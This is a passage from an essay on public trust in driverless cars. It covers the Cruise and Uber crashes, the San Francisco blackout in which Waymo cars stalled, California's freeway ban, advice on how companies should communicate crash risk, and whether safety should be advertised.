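Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that damaged public confidence and ended driverless programmes. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her, probably injuring her further.

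Cruise hadn't caused the first impact, and the company might have survived the second. But NHTSA found that Cruise's reports of the crash left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise stopped its driverless service the same month as the crash and never recovered. We can't tell from one case how much of this was due to the crash and how much to the omission. Still, the omission gave people a sound reason to doubt all of Cruise's other figures, because premise 1 requires a company to give its figures honestly as well as accurately.

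Two years later a Waymo killed KitKat, a shop cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours mourned the cat, and a city supervisor called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars, although the death did not change the count of human deaths. The reaction probably owed something to existing anger about who had allowed the cars into the city, since experiments suggest that a victim's name and face alone have little effect on average.

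On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes what followed. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, as programmed, but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before moving. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer. Videos showed cars standing at dark intersections with their hazard lights on while human drivers honked and steered around them. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night, with no crashes or injuries.

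Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in autonomous systems, contrasts the coverage with the roughly 115 Americans who die on the roads on an average day. The contrast is a little unfair, because those deaths come from all the driving in the country. If average drivers covered the distance that Waymo's cars did each day in early 2026, they would cause a death about once every five or six months. Residents also had a legitimate complaint, because hundreds of cars with the same software can all stop at once in an emergency, when a city most needs clear streets, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Injuries per mile don't measure that risk. Anyone who raises it is questioning premise 2, that the figures capture what matters, so a lower injury rate doesn't answer the objection.

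The same is true of California's decision on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune (November 2026), several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody crashed or was hurt, and it paused its freeway rides nationwide. Waymo's 82% figure excludes freeways, so it would have been irrelevant as a reply.

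State road-safety officials are impatient with reactions like these. Jonathan Adkins, the head of their association, GHSA, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also wants people to judge the cars by millions of miles of data and not by "a single viral video". The data are the better guide to how often the cars crash, but a video can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to count, as happened during the power cut.

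### What a company should tell people

The best evidence on explaining risks comes from chemical plants, vaccines and medical research. None of the studies behind the following advice involved driverless cars, so a company would have to test the advice to know whether it works for these cars.

A driverless car company should say openly that it gains from being believed. This advice comes from the manual for chemical plants, but the tests of the manual didn't cover it, and it may not raise trust at all. It is still worth following, because readers who discover the company's interest have a reason to suspect that someone hid it.

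The evidence is better for giving counts and rates along with percentages. The reviews of risk communication found that relative figures such as "82% fewer" make a difference seem larger and that absolute figures help people understand it. Units also need care. Smart Cities Dive left out the word "million" when it gave the human rate in the IIHS study as 4.06 crashes "per VMT" (vehicle mile travelled), which literally means about four crashes in every mile.

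Giving a range would also help, and it probably wouldn't make people trust the figure much less. In the survey by Kerr and colleagues, even a wide range barely reduced trust. When citing the IIHS study, a company could say that Waymo's cars had between 60% and 75% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers.

Put together, the advice might produce a notice like this:

*We sell these rides, so please check our figures. In 271 million miles on city streets, our cars were in about 183 crashes that hurt someone, and three of those were serious or fatal. We estimate that average human drivers would have been in about 1,000, or about 700 if we count only the crashes people report to the police. These figures don't cover freeways.*

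It is less stirring than "at least 841 people", but a hostile reader would find much less to take apart.

Outsiders need better data to check the figures. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before they could start reading, and they call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want a law that makes every company report its miles by month and place. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the data system is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

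The companies also write the crash accounts that outsiders must rely on. Jang had a language model read these accounts and compared the results with the fields that companies fill in on the same form. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, at least 20 had written accounts that didn't mention it. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck something, but the model recognised this from the text in only 7. Jang thinks the model picked up the companies' way of telling the story, which human readers might also do.

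Some experiments support reporting failures first. College students trusted cancer researchers more when the researchers pointed out the limits of their own work, and mock jurors in Johnson's asbestos trial seemed to stick to their opinions more when the company's expert had raised likely criticisms first. Admitting a limitation is much easier than admitting that a car has dragged someone, so these studies may make candour look easier than it is. Cruise's case suggests how much a lack of candour can hurt a company. A company could decide in advance which incidents it will publish and how quickly, including stalled cars and other failures that hurt nobody. It would then have fewer chances to decide under pressure that a detail doesn't matter.

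### Promising safety and making people feel it

A company with a good safety record will want to advertise it. But if Shariff and colleagues are right that safety promises worsened reactions to early crashes, doing so will make people react worse to the company's next crash. It might do better to advertise the comfort of the rides and the free time they give passengers.

Nobody appears to have tested this argument by showing people different advertisements and then news of a crash. The argument is strongest against promises of near-perfection. The claim "95% fewer serious crashes" is true of Waymo so far, but it is based on three crashes, and three more would lower the figure to 90%. A company that had built its reputation on the 95% figure would then have to explain the drop, even though 90% would still be remarkable.

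Slotkin argues that being safe and feeling safe are separate problems. He says the industry has worked on the first, but its strong safety data has not led people to trust its cars. His example of a field that handles both is health care, which has spent thirty years learning to manage the difference between them. He also thinks drivers set an impossible standard for machines because they overrate themselves.

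That last part of the diagnosis is doubtful, because the lesson on overconfidence in Shariff's experiment had no detectable effect on how safe people demanded that self-driving cars be. The distinction between being safe and feeling safe is more plausible. In the power cut, cars that were behaving cautiously looked broken, and a display or loudspeaker explaining why they had stopped might have changed how people on the street saw them. A smooth ride that shows passengers what the car detects might reassure a nervous person more than any table of crash rates. These are guesses, but a company could test them cheaply.

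A soothing design can make a car feel safe even if it isn't. Like the label "very low risk" on a vaccine, it can reassure people without showing them how large the risk is, and it would work equally well for a company with a bad record. Efforts to make people feel safe are defensible only where outsiders have confirmed that the cars are safe. At present, that is true only of Waymo's cars, on the kinds of streets the studies covered.

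The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. A company can leave safety out of its advertisements and still publish every crash. Advertisements and pleasant rides are for customers, who can choose a taxi for its comfort. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have the strongest claim to see the safety record, because they didn't choose the taxi and don't get a ride from it. A company that kept quiet about safety because of Shariff's worry would be withholding the record from them.
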